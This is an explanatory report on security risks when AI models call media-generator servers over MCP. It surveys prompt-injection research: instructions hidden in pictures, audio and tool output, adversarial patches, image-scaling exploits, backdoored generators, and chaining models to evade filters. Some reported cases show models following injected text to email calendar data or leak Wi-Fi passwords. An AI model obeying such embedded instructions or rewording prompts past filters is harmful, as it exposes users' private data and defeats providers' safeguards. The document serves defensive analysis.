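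The newer results therefore overturn the claim that more capable models are generally easier to poison. The reasoning behind that claim is still plausible, because a model that follows complex instructions well can also carry out a complex attack. Results for Anthropic's recent models suggest that training can outweigh this tendency, but some developers have achieved much less than others. A buyer can't infer a model's resistance to poisoning from its size, release date or general test scores.

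### Fixed attacks and persistent attackers

The low rates for the newest models may understate the risk. Shaikh and Montaruli tested every model on the same 45 scenarios, which they drew from published techniques, so some developers may have trained their models on similar examples. A real attacker can also keep rewriting a description until it works. When Li and colleagues used their automated method on older models, the success rate rose from 48.2% to 84.2% against GPT-3.5-turbo but barely changed against DeepSeek-R1.

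A persistent attacker can defeat a model that resists most attempts. In the competition, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants still broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the participants had help that most attackers lack, such as seeing the conversation in advance. But the operator of a popular image server can test descriptions privately before publishing one, and then reach thousands of users with it.

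The cross-framework tests were also shorter and simpler than the poster job. Each began with one user request, while the marketing employee might ask for five rounds of corrections, each giving the model another chance to follow the hidden instruction. None of the five legitimate tools was a media generator, so the study didn't measure a success rate for image prompts, which could well be higher. A well-trained model should treat a request to send a file to an unknown address as suspicious, but adding details from company documents to a prompt is often what the user wants.

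## Can the returned picture, sound or video carry instructions?

Researchers have shown that recent commercial models can read and act on instructions in pictures and sound files. But nobody appears to have published a demonstration in which a generator's output passes through an MCP server and leads the calling model to do something harmful.

### How hostile content gets into the result

In the simplest case, a dishonest server operator receives a normal poster from the generator and writes instructions across it or in a note added to the result. This can happen even when the generator works properly and the company running it is honest.

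The operator of an image server may also unknowingly download an open model that someone has tampered with. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes such an attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX-1. Both models contain text encoders, which turn the prompt into numbers that guide the picture. The researchers changed the encoders' source code so that it added a fixed adjustment to those numbers whenever a condition chosen by the attacker was met. The adjustment pushed the picture towards nudity or violence, which the models would normally suppress.

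The condition can be an ordinary word. *BlackMirror* (2026), which presents a method for detecting tampered generators by comparing prompts with pictures, includes test prompts in which "latte" or "kitty" triggers the hidden behaviour. Such a generator could draw the Fern kettle correctly in tests but produce the wrong picture when asked for a poster of the kettle beside a latte. Both attacks change what the picture shows. An attacker could presumably also train a generator that draws text well to include a sentence addressed to the calling model.

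Hostile content can reach the calling model even when neither the server nor the generator is malicious. Suppose the marketing employee wants a customer's comment on the poster, and the calling model copies one from a review site. If the comment is an instruction to AI assistants, the generator draws it as requested, and the calling model sees it again in a picture from a trusted server. The model has already read the instruction on the review site, so the poster only adds a second chance for the model to follow it. A reference image is riskier because the model may pass a link to the generator without looking at the picture. If the generator reproduces text from the reference, the calling model first sees that text in the result.

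Hostile text that a generator is asked to draw can also change the rest of the picture. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) describes "rendered-text injection", in which the main prompt is harmless and the attacker's content is only in the words to be drawn. The generator may depict what those words describe, sometimes while garbling the lettering.

### Notes, error messages and metadata

If the calling model will follow text returned with a picture, a hostile server can put its instructions there instead of hiding them in the picture. Zhao and colleagues built a tool with malicious output and ran it 15 times on each of ten combinations of host and model. The attack worked every time, because the hosts added the output to the conversation unfiltered and the models passed the harmful content on to the user. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and getting a model to repeat something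 is easier than getting it to make a harmful call. Fake error messages may work less well, since GPT-5 was resistant to them in MCP Security Bench.

How a host packages content also affects whether the model follows instructions in it. When Zhao and colleagues put a misleading instruction in a resource, Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in all 15 trials on Claude Desktop, which supplies resources as text files. On fast-agent, an open-source framework that inserts the content directly into the user's message, the same model followed it in two of 15 trials.

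Media files also contain metadata, such as a photograph's caption and author fields. A vision model normally receives only the decoded pixels, so an instruction in a caption field reaches it only if the host or another tool adds the metadata to the conversation as text. File names and resource link descriptions are more useful to an attacker because they are already text in the result.

### Writing in the picture

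Early tests suggested that attackers could easily use pictures to give assistants instructions. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested 306 cases with visible instructions in pop-ups, chats and emails on imitations of five web platforms. Assistants that control a whole computer completed the attacker's task in up to 51% of cases on some platforms, and assistants that work only in a browser did so in up to 100%. The browser assistants could also read the words in the page's code, so their results don't show the effect of pictures alone.

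In the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. Sending someone information looks like a normal part of replying to email. The finding is still useful for judging image servers because adding product details to an image prompt also looks normal.

Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, hid near-invisible text in photographs and got GPT-4-turbo to follow it in up to 64% of cases. This is weak evidence about current systems, because GPT-4-turbo was first released in 2023. The model also received only the photograph, with no competing user request, and it only had to write a specified word for the attack to count as a success.

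Newer models resist plain instructions in pictures much better. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tried instructions in the style of VPI-Bench on three commercial models and got the tool call they wanted in at most 18% of cases. They then developed a more effective attack. Because a command to do something competes with the user's request, they instead added a line at the top of the picture that told the model to begin its answer with the attacker's tool call. The model could comply and still answer the user. To extract a secret the attacker didn't know, the line gave only the start of a sentence that the secret would complete.

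The researchers used 100 scanned documents, each with an ordinary question about its contents. In one test, the developer's instructions told the model to use a tool only if the user's request required it. The attack succeeded only if the model called the tool with exactly the attacker's inputs. In the other, the instructions contained an invented person's private details and forbade the model to reveal them.

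Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, refined the line in up to 50 rounds. In each round, it wrote 32 versions, a judge scored the target model's response to each, and the best version became the starting point for the next round.

| Model | Exact tool call, plain instruction | Exact tool call, Repeat-After-Me | Private detail revealed, Repeat-After-Me |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 90% |
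| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 99% |

Most of the success against the two more resistant models came from repeated rewriting. Without it, lines from a library of earlier successes worked in only 6% of cases against each model. Successful attacks on Opus 4.7 took a median of 17 rounds, or about 540 attempts.

The operator of an image server might not do as well as Chen and colleagues, who knew the user's question and could practise on the exact model. When they reused lines developed against Opus 4.7, they got the exact tool call in 20% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 39% with Gemini. They also placed the picture in the user's message, whereas an MCP server's picture arrives in a tool result. They didn't test tool results, but they expect the attack to work less well there because developers train models to give tools less authority than users.

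The added line was also easy to see. Against Opus 4.7, it worked in 47% of cases at the top of the picture, 18% in the centre and 7% or fewer at the sides, and large lettering worked better than small. A user who looked at the poster would probably notice the line, but the calling model may make the harmful call before the user looks. If the host follows the server's labels for who should see each item, a dishonest server could also send the user a clean poster and the model an altered copy.

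Simple defences worked better for some models than others. Telling the model to treat text in images as data reduced the tool-call rate to 11% for Opus 4.7 and 14% for Gemini, but only to 36% for GPT-5.5. Shrinking the picture to half its resolution and enlarging it again cut GPT-5.5's rate to 4% but left Gemini's at 57%. The researchers didn't rewrite the attacks to get around these defences, and an attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

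Instructions in pictures are still usually less effective than instructions in text. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) compared the same commands as text and as images of a page, and found that models obeyed the images less often. Trouble reading the images didn't fully explain the difference. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses the effect as a defence by turning untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it.

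A hostile image server can send text and a picture together, which can work better than text alone. Chen and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, in a public chat where an attacker tried to make it overwrite one of its own settings files. Text alone never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding a picture raised the rates to 90% and 100%, respectively. The researchers then used one of the pictures and a text message on a real OpenClaw assistant, which downloaded and ran a malicious script.

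### Changes that people can't see or read

Fading the text hides it from people, but also from some models. When Chen and colleagues faded the line until it almost matched the page, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never made the call the attacker wanted, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still made it in 77% of cases.

An attacker can also alter a picture's pixels without adding text. With a copy of the model's weights, software can calculate how each small change to the pixels would affect the model's output, and keep adjusting the pixels until the model writes the attacker's command. A person may notice an odd texture but can't read a command in it.

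Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, tested such pictures on five open models that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. They trained a patch of 700 by 500 pixels for each model and put it on web pages that the model would visit during a harmless task. There were 15 harmful goals, including copying a private key and stopping a service. With two web pages and four harmless tasks, this gave 120 runs per model, or 600 in total:

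| Stage | Share of the 600 runs |
|---|---|
| The model's output contained the attacker's command | 84.5% |
| The agent's software accepted the output as the intended action | 47.0% |
| The computer changed as the attacker intended | 20.3% |

The attack on Qwen3.5-4B achieved its goal in 55.8% of runs, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B wrote the command every time but never caused the intended change. If the study had measured only how often the models wrote the command, UI-TARS would have ranked as the most dangerous of the five.

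The patch also had to be in exactly the right place. In a control test, it produced the command in 11 of 12 tries at its original position and in none of 96 tries elsewhere. An image server controls the whole picture, so it could place the patch precisely, but the patch might stop working if the host resizes the picture. Commercial models are harder to attack this way because their weights are secret. Chen and colleagues tried three methods that adjust pixels using other models' weights, and none got a commercial model to make the intended tool call in more than 10% of cases.

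Resizing can help an attacker too, because many hosts shrink large pictures before the model receives them. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures in which text appears only in the smaller version. The simplest way to shrink a picture is to keep one pixel from each block. Going from 4,096 × 4,096 pixels to 1,024 × 1,024 keeps one pixel in 16, so an attacker who changes only those pixels controls the whole small picture. Other methods blend neighbouring pixels but give some more weight than others, and the attacker changes the ones with the most weight. In Trail of Bits' example, shrinking turned a dark area red and left black lettering visible on it.

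The researchers used this technique against Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, while it was connected to an MCP server from the automation company Zapier. The default configuration automatically approved every MCP tool call. When a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, the assistant used Zapier's tools to email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The technique also worked on Gemini's website, Google Assistant and several other products.

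The attacker has to know how the host shrinks pictures. Trail of Bits worked this out by sending test patterns. An image server's operator could do the same with popular hosts, then return a poster large enough to need shrinking. Trail of Bits recommends that hosts limit the size of pictures instead of shrinking them, or at least show users exactly what the model receives.

### Speech and altered sound

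A malicious speech server can add a spoken sentence to the voice-over. The user will hear it if they listen to the whole recording, but by then a host that transcribes audio automatically will have passed the sentence to the calling model as text.

In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in 15-second clips using changes that sound like natural echo. These changes were designed to make a model write a chosen response whatever the user asked. The researchers prepared each clip using 100 user requests and tested it with 100 others. Across 13 open models that process sound directly, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour.

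Three of the models could use tools. The altered sound made them read the user's calendar and email its contents in 95%, 83% and 59% of trials. Mistral's Voxtral-Mini had the lowest rate, and often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. Clips prepared on open models also triggered unauthorised tool calls on three related commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, in 41% to 65% of trials.

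Chen and colleagues found that music hid the changes best, so a music generator's output would be a good place to hide them. Defences applied to the model's input or output did little to stop the attacks. Asking a model to check its own response caught only 28% of them. A detector that examined which parts of the input the model was attending to caught 93%, but only 69% once the attackers adapted to it.

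The attacker still needs the weights of the target model or a closely related model, and the calling model must receive the sound itself, not just a file path. Software that converts sound before the model receives it might allow other attacks. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a summary of a Black Hat Europe talk, lists audio conversion among the steps that attackers can exploit.

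A video can use the same methods in its frames and soundtrack. A viewer could easily miss a sentence that appears for a fraction of a second, but a model might still read it if the host includes that frame in the sample it sends.

### Which parts of the chain has anyone shown?

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes the closest case to an image server returning a picture that carries instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a file-reading tool to open a picture of a slide with an extra line of text on it. The model followed the instruction in that line, ran a command that sent the computer's saved Wi-Fi passwords to the attacker, and reported its task as complete. This suggests that a model can follow an attacker's instructions in a picture even when the picture arrives through a tool, although a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

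| What researchers have shown | Source | What differs from a hostile image server |
|---|---|---|
| A tampered generator makes pictures the attacker chose | *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* | The pictures weren't instructions to a calling model |
| A picture opened through a tool leads to data theft | *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* | The picture was an existing file, not a generator's output |
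| A picture leads to a harmful call through an MCP server | Trail of Bits | The user uploaded the picture |
| A picture makes a recent commercial model call a tool with exact inputs | *Repeat-After-Me* | The picture was in the user's message |

No experiment has yet tested whether a current model follows instructions in a picture that a generator returns in an MCP result. Nothing in the protocol prevents this, because a host that shows returned pictures to the calling model also shows it any writing in them. The success rate is harder to predict. The 47% for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 may be too high for a tool result, but a hostile server might raise its success rate by adding text and choosing which customers to attack.

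### Files and links that do harm without instructions

Even if the calling model resists every prompt injection, a file can cause damage before any model sees it, because the host first has to decode it. Zhao and colleagues warn that a server could build a file to exploit a bug in the decoder, or give a file the wrong type so that the host opens it with the wrong software. In the worst case, the file runs the attacker's code on the user's machine. In September 2023, for example, Google fixed a decoder bug in the widely used WebP image library that attackers were already exploiting.

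A server can also overload the host with an enormous result. The file can still be small, because a picture in a single colour compresses extremely well. At four bytes per pixel, a picture of 30,000 × 30,000 pixels takes up 3.6 GB of memory once decoded, so the host should check the dimensions before decoding it.

Whoever runs a linked site can see when someone opens the link and from which network address. A link can also carry data out. Some hosts automatically load any web picture that the model links to in its answer. If hostile text leads the calling model to write a picture link with the Fern's launch price in the URL, the host requests that URL and the price appears in the attacker's logs. This works even if the model has no email tool and the user doesn't click on anything.

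Other links depend on the user following them. Zhao and colleagues note that developers train models not to write phishing links, but that a model may still pass one on when it comes from a tool and looks legitimate. For example, a message from an image server saying that the full-size poster is available after logging in would look quite normal.

### Interfaces supplied by the server

MCP Apps, an optional extension to the protocol, lets a server supply an interactive page that the host displays inside the conversation. An image server might use one to let users crop the poster or adjust its colours. Under the protocol, the host runs the page in a sandboxed frame, where its code can't read the rest of the host's page or steal cookies. The server also declares a content security policy, which specifies the outside addresses the page may use. If the host doesn't support MCP Apps, the tool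 returns text instead, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation.

The page can call tools on its own server, so it isn't completely isolated. It can also ask the host to use the user's other connected tools, for example to schedule a meeting, if the user consents.

The sandbox restricts the page's code, but the page can still mislead the user. A malicious picture editor could have a button labelled "Save poster" that sends the host a request to email the price list. The user's protection would then depend on the host showing a consent message that names the real action and the recipient, and on the user reading it.

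### Pictures that mislead the user

A result can also do harm by deceiving only the person who looks at it. A dishonest server could change the price on a poster, remove a safety warning from a diagram or put false figures in a chart. The calling model might catch a change to words it specified, as it did with "Kettel", but it has nothing to check the other details against if it left them to the generator.

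Hidden advertising is harder to notice because the picture can otherwise be exactly what the user requested. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes how a company could get its logo into other people's pictures. The company blends the logo into some of the images in a high-quality collection and shares the collection online. A generator trained on the collection then adds the logo to suitable objects, such as a backpack, without any trigger word or visible loss of quality.

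The Fern poster could then show a rival's logo on a mug beside the kettle, even though the image server's operator made no mistake other than trusting the training data. Asking the calling model to look for logos might help with famous brands. But the attack also works with logos that were new to the generator, and the calling model may not recognise those either.

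## Whose content rules apply when one model calls another?

The makers of the calling model and the host, the server's operator, and the generator's provider can each have rules on harmful or deceptive media, and all of these rules apply at once. But each party sees only part of the job, so it may be unable to tell when a request breaks its rules.

The rules also differ. Suppose the marketing employee volunteers for a candidate in a local election and asks for an honest campaign poster. According to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*, Anthropic used to ban all campaign content but now bans only uses that deceive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. According to a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies, Midjourney, which runs an image generator, forbids making any pictures for political campaigns. If the image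 server used Midjourney, Claude could follow Anthropic's rules and still write a prompt that Midjourney prohibits, and the employee might never learn which company's rules they had broken.

### The same prompt can serve two purposes

Suppose the kettle company is preparing a safety leaflet. The employee wants a picture for a page headed "Never do this", showing a kettle with a damaged cable sparking beside a full sink. The calling model writes this prompt:

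```json
{
  "prompt": "Realistic photograph of an electric kettle on a wet worktop beside a full sink, frayed cable, bright sparks."
}
```

The leaflet and its heading are missing from the prompt because the model described only the scene. The server may rewrite the prompt again before forwarding it. Since nothing in the prompt shows that the picture is a warning, the provider's filter might reject a sensible request, or the generator might make the scene look glamorous.

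Somebody else might want a fake photograph to post with a complaint about a rival's kettle, and the generator could receive the same prompt. The calling model might refuse if the user explained the plan, but the generator's provider can't tell the two requests apart.

| Party | What it usually sees | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calling model | The conversation, and sometimes the picture | The provider's rules, and what happens to the picture later |
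| Image server's operator | The prompt, any reference picture and the result | The rest of the conversation |
| Generator's provider | The prompt as the server forwards it, and the picture | The conversation, and often who the user is |
| Host | The conversation, the tool calls and their results | Anything that happens behind the server |

### Safe models in an unsafe combination

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) argued that testing models one at a time misses some kinds of misuse. Many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. An attacker can give the difficult part to a capable model with strong safeguards, which can complete it without breaking its own rules, and the harmful part to a weaker model with few safeguards. In the paper's formal version, the attacker has a set of models and, at each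 turn, uses everything received so far to choose a model and a prompt. The attacker wins if any output has the harmful property.

In one experiment, researchers tried to make good pictures of nude people doing specified activities. DALL·E 3 almost never produced one, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model, usually drew the scenes badly. When DALL·E 3 made an innocent picture and a version of Stable Diffusion edited it, the pair succeeded in 14%, 30% and 54% of cases across three sets of 100 prompts. The best results with a single model were 4%, 2% and 12%. The single-model tests included some in which Stable Diffusion did both steps, so splitting the task into two steps doesn't explain the gain.

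These models are now old, and the researchers planned the steps themselves. MCP could make the same approach easier, because a calling model can pass a picture from one generator to another within a conversation.

Stable Diffusion counted as safe in this experiment only because its images were poor. A filter on its output could have stopped the attack, although people who run an open model on their own machine can leave it out. The result is strong evidence that one well-guarded model doesn't make a chain safe, but it doesn't show that filtering every generator would fail.

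*OrchJail* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that image agents chaining several tools can produce prohibited pictures even when each step looks harmless, because usually nothing checks the whole chain.

### Filters, a final check and shared context

One response is for the calling model to refuse to write harmful prompts and for the provider to refuse to carry them out. This catches openly harmful requests, but not steps that look harmless on their own.

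Retries can also get a prompt past the provider's filter. If the server reports a refusal as an ordinary tool error, the calling model may keep rewording the prompt until it passes, even if nobody meant to evade the rules. The server could label refusals separately from other errors, and the host could then ask the user before allowing another attempt.

Another response is to check the finished picture, regardless of how many models worked on it or which of them added the harmful part. The host is a good place for this check because it receives the results from every server, though it would first have to fetch any picture that arrives as a link. A final check could have caught the nude pictures in Jones and colleagues' experiment. But it can't distinguish the safety leaflet from the fake complaint, because the picture may be identical in both.

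Shared context could help with that. For example, the image server might add an input called `purpose`, which the calling model could fill in with "warning picture for a safety leaflet". The provider would then have a reason to allow the sparks, and the generator could make the scene look like a warning. But a dishonest user can invent a purpose, and the provider can't verify it. The extra text also reveals more about the user's plans to outside companies.

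OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* allow a tool to request a short, task-specific statement of the user's intent if this meaningfully improves the result, but not the full conversation history.

A final check is the most effective of the three responses against pictures that are harmful in themselves. The calling model usually has the best chance of detecting pictures that are harmful only because of how someone uses them, but only if the user reveals the intended use.

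### Anthropic keeps most media generators out of its directory

Anthropic's directories exclude software that uses AI models to generate images, video or audio, unless Anthropic has given written permission. Design software that creates visual aids such as slides, diagrams, charts and logos is an exception. It may generate images as part of a design workflow, provided the developer doesn't offer standalone image generation as a primary service. A poster-design program that can add a generated background might qualify, but the kettle company's image server would not, because it draws whatever the prompt describes.

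An earlier version of Anthropic's policy limited the exception to design servers that could create only "non-human-like visual outputs". That wording suggests a concern about pictures of people, but Anthropic gives no reason for excluding media generators in either version of the policy or in its published checklist for developers. It says only that it may revisit the restriction. Anthropic also excludes software that moves money or serves advertisements.

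Software that Anthropic does accept has to follow rules on its tool descriptions:

- A description must state narrowly and clearly what the tool does and when Claude should use it, and it must match what the tool really does.
- It must not cause confusion with other listed software.
- It must not make Claude call outside tools, or interfere with Claude's use of other tools, unless the user wants this.
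- It must not contain hidden or encoded instructions, or send Claude to an outside source for instructions on how to behave.

The checklist adds that Anthropic rejects descriptions that promote products, try to override system instructions or tell Claude to behave in ways unrelated to the tool. Together, these rules prohibit the poisoning, shadowing and advertising that researchers have demonstrated.

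Under other rules, software may take only the data it needs from the user's context and may not collect extra conversation data, even for its logs. It may not extract data from Claude's memory, chat history or the user's uploaded files. Developers may not help users get around Claude's safeguards, and their servers must call the developers' own APIs or APIs they legitimately pass requests to.

Users can still connect an excluded server by choosing "Add custom connector" in Claude and entering the server's web address. Readers of Hugging Face's article confirmed that this worked for its image generators, though two said it required a paid Claude account. One also had to give the image tools permission to write and delete.

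The exclusion therefore makes generators harder to find, but it doesn't stop Claude from calling them. As a side effect, generator servers that users add by hand don't have to meet the directory's rules on descriptions and data, and they miss whatever protection its review provides. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still applies to the user, because its universal standards cover every use of the company's products.

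### OpenAI has no explicit ban

OpenAI doesn't explicitly exclude media generators from the plugin directory that ChatGPT shares with Codex, its programming assistant. But a plugin has to do something these products can't already do. ChatGPT can make pictures, so OpenAI might reject a plain image generator and accept one with an unusual ability.

OpenAI also requires plugins to suit users as young as 13, so a generator that makes sexual pictures can't qualify. Plugins can't sell subscriptions or credits, which is how many generators charge, but users can sign in to an account they already pay for. OpenAI doesn't approve plugins that mainly act as unofficial connectors to another company's service, so an operator that resells access to someone else's generator would need that company's permission.

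OpenAI's rules on advertising to the model are more specific than Anthropic's. OpenAI tells developers to avoid tool names such as `best` or `pick_me`, and it bans descriptions that compare a plugin with its rivals or encourage the model to prefer it. Developers also may not use tool metadata to seek secrets, direct unauthorised data transfers or conceal what the tool does.

Like Anthropic's custom connectors, ChatGPT apps can run before they reach the directory. According to OpenAI's *Build with the Apps SDK*, developers with access to the Developer Mode setting can build and test their own apps in ChatGPT.

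### What happens to provenance marks when a server edits a file

A provenance mark records where a file came from, for example that an AI model made it. Content Credentials are signed records, stored with the file, of how it was made and edited. Watermarks are faint patterns embedded in the pixels or sound.

Suppose the generator returns the Fern poster with both a signed record and a watermark. The image server crops the poster, converts it from PNG to JPEG and sends it to the host. Cropping and converting create a new file, and the server's software may not copy the signed record into it. Opper's *EU AI Act Article 50*, a guide from an AI software company, warns that re-encoding a picture usually removes Content Credentials and making a thumbnail almost always does. According to Opper, watermarks survive cropping, compression and re-encoding much better, though a heavy edit could still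 damage one.

Copying the old record into the new file wouldn't fully solve the problem, because its signature was made for the original picture and doesn't match the cropped one. Editing software that supports Content Credentials can instead sign a new record that includes the crop. The base64 encoding that MCP uses doesn't damage the record, because decoding it restores the same file.

The marks can also disappear after the poster leaves the server, such as when a website automatically compresses the picture or someone takes a screenshot, which doesn't include the signed record. A poster without a mark may therefore still be AI-generated. The calling model may not notice the loss, because it normally receives only the pixels.

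### Who has to mark and label the poster in the European Union?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system for professional purposes. If the marketing employee makes the poster at work, the kettle company is the deployer.

| Duty | Who has it in the kettle example | Applies from |
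|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | The assistant's provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated media so that software can detect it | The image system's provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Visibly label deep fakes | The kettle company | 2 August 2026 |

All three duties now apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, set the later date for marking, and that grace period ended three days ago. Companies don't have to mark pictures they generated before 2 August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

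The image server's operator may count as a provider even if another company runs the generator. Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to practice* explains how a company that builds its product around someone else's model can take on the marking duty. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the operator may rely on marks added by the model's supplier, but it must still show that its own system complies, which would be hard if the system strips those marks when cropping an image.

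The Commission exempts minor cropping and format conversion because they don't substantially change a picture, so cropping an ordinary photograph doesn't create a duty to mark it as AI-generated. The exemption seems unlikely to excuse an operator that removes the marks from a picture its own system has just generated.

The finished poster needs a mark because people will see it, but the prompt that the calling model sends to the generator does not if it passes only between machines. The Commission also expects an AI agent to identify itself as AI to its user at key steps, including when it relies on another AI system's output.

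The kettle company's duty depends on what the poster shows. Under the AI Act, a deep fake can depict an object as well as a person, if it looks like something real and would falsely seem authentic. The Commission's examples include an advertisement that uses AI to make a product look better than it is. A realistic kettle generated from only a written prompt could easily count as a deep fake. A photograph of the real Fern on an AI-generated oak table probably wouldn't, as long as the picture doesn't mislead people about the kettle.

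If the poster is a deep fake, people must be able to see the label without special software, so the provider's hidden marks aren't enough. Works that are evidently creative or satirical can use a less intrusive label, but a purely commercial poster is unlikely to qualify. A label doesn't make a picture lawful, so it wouldn't excuse the fake complaint about the rival's kettle.

Some pictures are illegal whatever the companies' own rules allow. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that since 2 December the EU has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers both selling and using such systems.

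The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) says the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. The translations are now available on the European Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which describes the guidelines as adopted.

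Providers can also sign a voluntary code of practice, which the law firm Paul, Weiss summarises in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*. About 190 organisations had signed by 31 July. For pictures, signatories generally have to combine at least two kinds of mark, such as signed metadata and a watermark, because no single technique is good enough. They also have to offer a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge.

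The kettle company could use such a detector to check whether the poster's marks survived the image server. But it would need to know whose detector to use, and MCP doesn't require a server to name its generator. To remove this obstacle, the code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027.

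## What can approval, vetting and pinning catch?

Most checks on an MCP server compare it with something a person approved earlier, so they are better at catching impostors and later changes than at catching an operator who was dishonest from the start. Several also rely on a person reading an approval prompt, and evidence suggests people often approve without reading.

### Registries and directories

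Anyone can publish a server in the official MCP registry. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found no effective vetting in the registries it examined. One of them, mcp.so, exposed a working GitHub token. A stranger could use such a token to add malicious descriptions to a legitimate server. Company directories such as Anthropic's are stricter, but Anthropic's excludes most media generators.

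In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026 and scanned the code of 14,353. The scan found no openly poisoned tool descriptions. This is reassuring about crude attacks, but the scanner looked only for known patterns and recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of 13,051 code repositories.

A review can also go out of date quickly. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or address. At least half of those made their first change within a day. The servers that changed included 370 that kept their name but moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't store the tool definitions that the calling model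 reads.

Rechecking descriptions helps only if it covers every server. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, found that focusing on servers with a history of changes misses too many outdated descriptions. Popularity is also a poor substitute for review. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a project's GitHub stars and its security findings, although among projects of similar size and age, more stars were a weak sign of better security.

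### Signed definitions

A digital signature can show who wrote a definition and whether anyone has altered it since. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose adding signatures to MCP in four steps:

1. The tool's provider uses a private key to sign the name, description, schema, version number and required permissions.
2. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key and can hide or block a tool that fails.
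3. The user approves the tool, and the client stores its version number and a fingerprint of the definition.
4. When the definition arrives again, the client compares it with the stored one. If the version is newer, or the content has changed under the same version number, the client asks the user again.

This would stop a stranger from passing off a tool as the kettle company's usual image server. Bhatt and colleagues say it also counters tool poisoning, but they use that term to mean impersonation. A dishonest operator could still sign a description that contains hidden instructions.

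ETDI has drawbacks too. Providers have to protect their keys, hosts have to support the scheme, and users get more approval requests. Bhatt and colleagues published a prototype but didn't measure how many attacks it stops.

### Settings to choose when connecting a server

If the host shows the whole tool definition, the user may spot an instruction to open private files. But an instruction to "match current campaign pricing" could pass for ordinary advice, and automated scanners also miss many such phrasings. Few marketing employees will take the time to study the definitions of 40 tools.

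Limiting access works even if nobody spots the attack. The kettle company can restrict its file server to a folder of approved photographs. It can give the image server its own account key that can make pictures but not delete them, and cancel that key without disturbing other services. With a prepaid balance of $20, a runaway video loop would stop after 33 clips at 60 cents each.

These limits take time to set up, and some legitimate jobs will fail until someone loosens them. They also can't protect information that the model is allowed to read. If the launch price is already in the conversation, an image prompt that includes it costs no more than any other prompt.

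### What the specification asks of the host

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, there "SHOULD" always be a human able to refuse tool calls. In technical standards, a capitalised SHOULD is a recommendation that developers may depart from for a good reason, while MUST is a requirement. The specification also doesn't require a particular approval screen, so a host that approves image calls automatically can still comply.

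The rule that clients have to distrust annotations from untrusted servers is a MUST, but each client decides for itself which servers to trust.

Four of these annotations, called hints, describe a tool's behaviour. For an honest `generate_image` tool that saves every picture as a new file, they would be:

| Hint | Question it answers | Default | `generate_image` | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | No | It creates a file |
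| Destructive | Can it delete or overwrite something? | Yes | No | It only adds files |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | No | A repeat makes a second picture and may cost money |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes | Yes | It sends the prompt to an outside generator |

An `edit_image` tool that replaces the original image should be marked destructive. None of the four hints covers what a call costs or whether the operator keeps the prompt, two of the main things a user would want to know about a generator.

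In March 2026 the maintainers of Model Context Protocol wrote that a client can use the hints to skip confirmation for a read-only tool from a trusted server, warn the user before a destructive call, or block open-world tools once the conversation includes private data. Few clients used the hints fully, and none showed them in approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

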